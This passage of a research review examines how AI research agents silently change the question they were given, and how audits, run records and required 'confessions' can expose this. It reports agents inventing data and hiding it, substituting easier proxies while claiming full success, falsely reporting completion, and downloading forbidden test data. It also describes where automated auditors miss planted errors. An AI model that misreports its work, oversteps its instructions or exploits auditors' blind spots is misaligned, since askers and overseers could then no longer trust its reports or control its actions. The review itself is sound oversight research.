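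XCIENTIST's traffic project came close to this. The task was to improve Graph WaveNet, an existing forecasting model, by adding corrections to its predictions. XCIENTIST's first version replaced Graph WaveNet instead and had an average error of 1.723, compared with Graph WaveNet's 1.588. Later versions restored Graph WaveNet, and the final one reduced the error to 1.556.

Suppose the replacement had performed better and XCIENTIST had kept it. The system could have revised its design documents and reported that its new model beat Graph WaveNet. The design, code, results and claim would all agree, so the audit would mark the claim as supported. But a traffic agency that already used Graph WaveNet would still not know whether corrections would improve it.

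In one case from the human review, XCIENTIST reported that a technique made training more stable, but it had measured only the final error. Both the automated auditor and the reviewers marked the claim as drifted. Rewriting it as a claim about final error could remove the mismatch, but as with the energy-efficiency paper, the correction could leave the original question unanswered if the brief had asked about stability.

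XCIENTIST's planning instructions tell it to keep the topic, hypothesis and main mechanism of an already developed idea, but the audit does not measure whether it follows them. Measuring this would require a fourth relation, from the brief to the final claim, and the auditor would have to use the original brief, not the latest version of the design. The stored design versions would then show when the question changed and what prompted the change.

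### Good evidence for the wrong priority

Tian and colleagues' audit of ForeSci answers supports the same point about sourcing. In the planning answer that scored 0.892 for traceability, the agent had to rank five research directions over a six-month period for visual world models, which predict how a scene will develop. It put "embodied evaluation", which would test whether the models help a robot or other agent make better decisions, last because the metrics and tools for it were immature. The reference answer put it first for much the same reason. The field already had plausible models but lacked evidence that they improved such decisions.

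A language model scores traceability by extracting three key decisions from an answer and judging how well the most similar passages in the agent's evidence support each one. An agent can therefore score highly by giving well-sourced reasons for a poor choice. The sources may show that the tools are immature, but that can be a reason either to wait or to start building them. Tian and colleagues concluded that the answer had drifted in scope, causal role and priority. But it did rank the five options as asked, and a team with only six months might reasonably prefer a more mature field, so this is not a clear case of question drift.

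Factuality and agreement with the reference decision were both clearly lower when drift was moderate or severe. Persuasiveness and traceability had only a weak or mixed association with drift. In a separate sample of answers from one model, drift had a rank correlation of −0.61 with agreement with the reference and −0.56 with factuality. But "factuality" here also depends on the reference, because it measures whether an answer's claims match those drawn from later research. An ordinary check of whether the cited sources support a report would be closer to the traceability score.

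Tian and colleagues also added a check between gathering evidence and writing the final answer. Drift, scored from 0 to 3, fell by an average of 0.16, about a tenth of its original level. When an agent had to advise on where to publish a project, the check resembled a comparison with the brief. It compared the agent's answer with the user's description of the project to find cases where the agent had credited the project with another paper's contribution or with results the project did not yet have. Average drift on these tasks fell from 1.48 to 1.29. Qwen3-235B both wrote the answers and scored their drift, so an independent grader should confirm the improvement.

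### What auditors miss with only the paper

Auditing the run record takes more work than reading the report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how much the extra material helps, using projects by two systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. The systems had to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, a task invented for the study so that the models could not have seen it in training.

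For each of four flaws, the team assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. It inserted some flaws by hand because they were rare or absent in the systems' own work. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, then looked for the flaw in two conditions. In one it saw only the task description and the paper, and in the other it also saw the logs and code.

| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
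|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the auditor performed at about chance, with an overall F1 of 0.48. With the logs and code, it caught 78% of the flawed projects and its F1 rose to 0.75, but it also flagged 30% of the sound ones. At those rates, if one project in ten were flawed, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct.

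The paper is not enough partly because systems do not always use the data they are given. In seven of 40 runs, Luo and colleagues found that a system had used only part of the supplied data or created its own dataset, and some of the papers did not mention this. In three runs, AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy, although the team had deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the supplied test examples, which should have limited accuracy to 80% or 70%. A system that tests its method on different data has changed part of the question, and a reader of the paper may have no way to tell.

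Newer auditors also perform poorly without the run's records. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) collected 50 claims from each of three research systems that had built programs to classify variable stars. They altered 25 claims in each set to make the results look better, and repeated this with five different selections. When GPT-5.6 Sol tried to identify the altered claims from the reports alone, its average F1 was between 0.14 and 0.32, depending on the system. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so the auditor must have missed most of the altered claims.

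### Having the records is not always enough

The GPT-5.6 Sol auditor had an F1 of 0.965 with the full records of DiscoveryAgent, Queen and colleagues' own system. Its F1 was lower with the records of Kosmos, another research system, and of a general coding agent. Every system had kept records of its work, so Queen and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily an auditor could find the relevant evidence.

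One altered claim in the Kosmos test gave the coverage of one colour band in the star data as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the dataset summary only pointed to another file that contained the true value. Another altered claim gave the rate at which the program confused two rare types of star as 34% instead of 43%. Five of nine auditors noticed this change. The correct figure was buried in the output of a code notebook.

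In the coding agent's test, the team deleted a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to measure its final performance. Doing both can make a model look better than it is. All three auditors missed the deletion, although the evidence remained, scattered across separate experiments. An auditor who checks a report claim by claim can easily miss such an omission because the report may contain no false sentence. An undisclosed change to the question is hard to spot for the same reason.

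The test measures how well auditors find planted errors, and the team that designed it also designed the best-performing records. All the planted errors are forms of claim drift, so a perfect score would not show that any of the reports answered its brief.

A small experiment with people gave similar results. Queen and colleagues gave eight reviewers an hour to find errors planted in a paper. Four had only the paper and its code, and together found one planted error. The other four also had the full records and an AI agent to search them, and found 3.5 each on average. The groups were very small, and the benefit of the records can't be separated from that of the AI agent. The better-equipped group also reported 19 findings that matched no planted error, which may have been false alarms or genuine faults.

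An audit of the run's records also revealed that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data for a protein benchmark, against the team's instructions. The team restored the system to its state before the download, tightened the restrictions and repeated the later work. The auditor needed the instructions as well as the log, because a download is a violation only if the instructions forbid it.

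### When the brief matters more than the logs

The brief that Luo and colleagues set defined two measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with more varied shapes and the other to those with more varied colours. In 16 of 40 runs, AI Scientist v2 reported neither and instead used alternatives such as F1, training loss or a measure it had devised itself. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems were choosing measures to make their results look better.

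Agent Laboratory always used at least one of the two measures, but its choice depended on their order in the brief. It used only the shape measure in all 20 runs where that measure came first, and both measures in 17 of the 20 runs where the colour measure came first.

A claim about F1 can match the code and the results, so it could pass XCIENTIST's audit. To notice the substitution, a checker has to compare the paper's measures with the two in the brief, which does not require logs or code. The Gemini auditor had the task description and was told to look for substituted metrics, but when the paper was all it had to audit, it detected metric misuse no better than chance. That test also included selective reporting, which a paper can conceal, so it does not show how often the auditor would miss an openly reported substitution.

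## Model confessions: requiring the agent to declare its departures

The checks described so far rely on someone other than the agent to notice that the question has changed. Since the agent often makes the change, another approach is to require it to declare the change. The COMPare audit of clinical trials found that people rarely volunteer this information, but an agent's instructions can require a declaration with every report.

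### What a declaration should contain

In an invented example, a city council asks an agent whether free bus travel reduced car traffic. The agent finds that the city stopped counting cars before the policy began, so it studies bus journeys instead. A usable declaration would look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original wording | Did free bus travel, introduced in January 2025, reduce car traffic in the city centre? |
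| New wording | Did bus journeys into the city centre increase after January 2025? |
| When it changed | After the search for traffic counts, before the agent opened the bus data |
| Why it changed | The city stopped counting cars in 2023 |
| What the new answer says about the old question | If bus journeys did not increase, free travel probably took few cars off the road |
| What it does not say | Whether car traffic fell, since new passengers may previously have walked or cycled |
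| Did the asker agree? | No, the agent did not ask |

Researchers sometimes publish parts of such a record. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, gives the original plan, the replacement and the reason for one departure. Its team had planned to extract data with one language model but switched to another because of cost and coverage. The team keeps smaller deviations in a separate register, which readers have to request. An agent should give the person who asked the question a record of any changes to it without waiting for a request.

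The time of a change matters mainly because it shows which results the agent had already seen. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports this timing well. Its team amended the evaluation plan to count a pilot as the first run, and says it did so after seeing the results of three later runs and before starting the next. Readers can then decide how much to trust the amended plan.

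The agent's account of the timing may be wrong, so the software that runs the agent should supply the dates. In the studies behind *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI agent designed, ran and wrote up the research under a human author's direction. One analysis was registered a day after the agent had computed the result, in a document stating that the registration came first. The paper discloses this and lists the document as withdrawn.

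The record also needs to include changes the asker makes. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) studied the logs of coding agents in seven projects, where automatic checks recorded undeclared changes to the work. Most came from the human authors' requests during the work or from the software environment, and the agent doing the work caused only one. If the council had asked for bus figures halfway through, a checker with only the first brief would wrongly conclude that the agent had drifted.

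### Confessions as a separate task

In December 2025 OpenAI described training models to write "confessions". After answering, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and reports whether it followed each one. Training rewards this report separately from the answer, so an accurate admission need not lower the answer's reward. If one grade covered both, admitting a fault could lower it, and training could then teach the model to hide its faults.

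For the bus brief, a confession could list "measure car traffic" as an instruction and mark it as unmet. The council would then know that something was missing, but to use the report it would also need the rest of the record, especially the new wording and how the new answer bears on the old question.

A confession can miss a real departure or admit one that did not happen, so a test of confessions has to measure both rates.

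An agent can't declare a misreading it hasn't noticed. When Aletheia confused two kinds of convolution, an honest confession would have stated that it had proved what Erdős asked. Cummins and colleagues think some human researchers also fail to report deviations from their registered plans because they don't notice them, as checking is laborious.

An agent's check of its own work can repeat the mistake it is meant to catch. In one run described in *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which agents write follow-ups to scientific papers, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program for launching experiments included them at only one. The agent then built its completion check from the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments were missing. If asked whether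 it had followed its plan, the agent would have had apparently good evidence for wrongly answering yes.

A partial remedy is for every report to include the question the agent answered, even when it has detected no departure from the brief. This can reveal a misreading the agent has missed. If Aletheia had stated which kind of convolution its proof concerned, a mathematician could have spotted the error without reading the proof. The agent has to use its own words and define the terms, because a copy of the brief would not show how the agent interpreted it.

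### How often agents leave departures out

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models research tasks that they could not honestly complete. The correct response was to stop and explain why. In three of the tasks, the data file was empty or had far too little data for the report the agent had to write. Each model attempted each of these three tasks three times with instructions that forbade it to stop, ask for clarification or report failure, and three times with instructions that left out those rules.

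| | Reporting failure forbidden | Rule removed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 63 | 63 |
| Agent invented data | 36 | 35 |
| Agent did not disclose this | 13 | 2 |
| Share of inventions not disclosed | 36% | 6% |

The instructions barely changed how often agents invented data, but they greatly changed how often agents admitted it. Agents may have hidden some of the invention because the first set of instructions banned reports of failure. Anyone who wants honest declarations should therefore tell the agent that "I could not answer this" is an acceptable result. Yang and colleagues write that every model invented data in all three tasks, but their table shows invented data in only 12 of the 21 first-round runs.

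The benchmark's "specification downgrade" category is closer to question drift than inventing data is. In this category, the agent quietly simplifies the task and claims to have met the original requirements. The agent did this in only one of 21 runs, which all came from three tasks. With so few runs, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 24%. Yang and colleagues labelled the runs themselves and did not measure how well the annotators agreed.

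Other studies found that agents often hid incomplete work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of the reports on incomplete runs were misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Skipping files can change the population that a report covers. A company that asks about all its contracts but gets an analysis of three quarters of them may draw the wrong conclusion about the rest.

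Agents seldom mention what they have not done. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions. The average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions, a low share that is to be expected because a report has to be shorter than a log. But only 5.3% of the 20,641 claims in the reports were about something the agent had not done, or roughly one such claim for every five sessions. A brief therefore has to ask explicitly for declarations of this kind, such as a statement that the agent did not measure car traffic.

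Agents can also report success after doing real work on the wrong thing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 of the unfaithful claims it studied (69.3%) as overstatements of success. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the changes to the project's main repository, while the pull request it was supposed to update used a branch in the contributor's own copy. The tests could not reveal this because they checked only the code, not where it was uploaded.

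### Required progress reports

Requiring a specific declaration does not guarantee an accurate one. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested agents in simulated telecom support. The agents had to end every message to the customer with a label showing whether they were gathering information, ready to act, partly finished or finished. The researchers worked out the correct label from the state of the simulated system.

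Of the eleven models that completed the full test, seven supplied the label at least 93% of the time and four hardly ever did. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 labeled their stage correctly in 91–99% of cases before acting, only 6–12% while working, and 87–89% after finishing. Most of the wrong labels named an earlier stage, so these agents were mostly failing to update their reports, not exaggerating their progress. By contrast, once the researchers removed formatting that broke the rules, GPT-6 Astra's labels were always right in the middle of a task but only 48% right after completion.

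In a separate scripted test of nine models, the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the test can't separate their effects, and an agent might reasonably have considered its own part finished. Still, an agent that can't do what the asker wanted is in a similar position, and declarations matter most in such cases.

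These labels show that the accuracy of a required report can depend on when the agent writes it. But they are about progress, so they do not measure how well agents declare a changed question. Reminders helped only slightly in the scripted tests, by at most 9.3 percentage points.

### Judging work by its stated purpose

An agent's notes from the start of an experiment can be better evidence than its later explanation. In an example from *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, an agent was supposed to measure one version of an experiment. Before writing any code, it chose a different version because that one was easier to implement. It reported the number from that version and never measured the specified one. A checker who found the early note about this choice would know when and why the agent switched.

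*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) requires an automated auditor to judge an experiment by the purpose the agent stated at the start, not by how the final output describes it. One model reads the full run record in segments, notes the goals, limits and results, and answers 22 questions about each segment. One question is whether the experiment's stated purpose addresses the task itself or "an easier proxy". Others ask whether the agent changed its plan after a bad result to get a more favourable one, whether it rewrote the record as if it had planned the change from the start, and whether doubts it expressed while working appear in the final report. A second model checks each suspected fault and looks for others.

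Comparing a declaration with the agent's earlier notes can expose a misleading reason. If an agent wrote "bus data are easier to get" when it began and later declared that bus data were "more informative", the auditor should believe the earlier note. XCIENTIST's audit accepts a documented revision if the later claims match it, but RIDAR's auditor is not allowed to dismiss a fault merely because the agent admitted it. The auditor can also compare the agent's stated purpose with the task to find a misreading. The method depends on agents recording their real purposes, and a run with few notes gives the auditor little to compare.

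To test RIDAR, seventeen AI researchers marked violations in 60 runs. For the open-ended research tasks, each of them examined a run based on a paper they had submitted, so they knew the subject well. RIDAR found 83% of the violations they had marked, and 87% of its findings matched one of theirs. The first model had the whole record and a detailed list of questions, but its single pass found only 39% of the violations. The second model's search for omissions raised this to 83%, while precision fell from 93% to 87%.

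These figures combine 14 types of violation, including invented citations and misuse of test data, so they don't show how well RIDAR detects when an agent substitutes an easier proxy.

Siow and colleagues then ran RIDAR on 300 other runs. It reported 3,964 violations, with at least one in 299 of the runs. If its precision was the same as before, about 500 of these were false alarms. Two types made up 57.6% of the total: misdescribing work the agent had actually done, and overstating results or hiding their limitations. This supports the rule against relying on the agent's later description.

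Another version of RIDAR sends feedback while the agent is working. In 60 pairs of runs, this reduced the average number of violations left at the end from 14.9 to 9.4. RIDAR's own detector counted them, using the same criteria as the feedback, so the agents may partly have learned to satisfy that detector. Early feedback on question drift also lets the asker reject the new question before the agent uses its budget on it.

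### Agents told to keep records

*Into the Unknown* is the closest 2026 test of agents keeping such records. Scientists proposed 15 follow-up studies and set conditions for each. Nine agents attempted all 15 and had to submit a paper with its code and logs. The required files included a timestamped plan written before the evaluation and a record of attempted work. The agents knew the conditions in advance and had no time limit.

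Of the 135 submissions, 128 had inadequate files or records. That figure includes problems such as missing training logs, so it doesn't measure how often agents made undeclared changes. The team also read the logs of 64 submissions. In 21 of them (33%), the agent had, without permission, replaced required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower objective. The 33% figure comes much closer to measuring how often agents changed the task without approval, although some of the papers may have disclosed the change.

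In 34 of the 64 submissions, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement but documented the shortfall or continued with a worse solution instead of trying to fix it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed one target and did worse than the baseline on all three materials used to test generalisation, then wrote a paper about those results. This was honest, but it did not meet the scientist's objective. Requiring agents to declare changes could encourage this behaviour if they learn that admitting a shortfall is enough to finish the task. Requiring the asker to agree to any material change would make it harder for agents to finish that way.

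The newest models kept more truthful records. GPT-6 Astra met every integrity condition on 11 of its 15 submissions, while six of the nine agents had no submission that met them all. But GPT-6 Astra also graded the submissions, so it may have favoured its own work.

### When an explanation misleads the reviewer

A declaration might make a bad substitution look more acceptable, because language models write convincing explanations. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that language-model judges treat an agent's confident statements as evidence that it completed its task. In a test where agents left no closing message, the judges instead treated long, complex sequences of actions as a sign of success, and the best judge scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. These judges were deciding whether a task was complete, but a confident reason for changing the question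 could influence them in the same way.

A declaration may also leave the misleading conclusion in place. Yang and colleagues found that agents often described a problem in a limitations section but did not change their main findings, tables or recommendations. The bus report could explain that no traffic counts existed and still have the headline "Free buses cut traffic". A reader who saw only the headline would be misinformed.

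The main argument for declarations is that they show a reviewer where to look, but they can also influence what the reviewer leaves unchecked. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) offers some evidence of both effects. AI agents checked whether a paper's code reproduced its results, sometimes with a checklist from the paper's authors. In all three runs with a complete checklist, the agents skipped the full computation because the authors' estimate of its running time exceeded the agents' 30-minute limit. They tried the smaller analysis that the authors had specified and found that its script was missing. One agent without a checklist traced the values in a table back to the data and inspected the code that had generated them.

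The most useful parts of a declaration are the original wording of the question and the agent's changed wording, because a reviewer can compare them with the brief and the report's conclusion without trusting the agent. The agent's reason for the change is harder to check and more likely to persuade, so reviewers should compare the wordings and decide whether the difference matters before they read the reason. They should also look for undeclared changes, since an agent may declare a small change but miss a large one.

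An experiment could test how much the agent's reason for a substitution affects reviewers. They would receive reports with good and bad substitutions in three versions: with no declaration, with only the original and substituted wordings, and with both wordings and the reason. If the reason made reviewers accept more bad substitutions but no more good ones, it would be safer to withhold it until they had given a first verdict.
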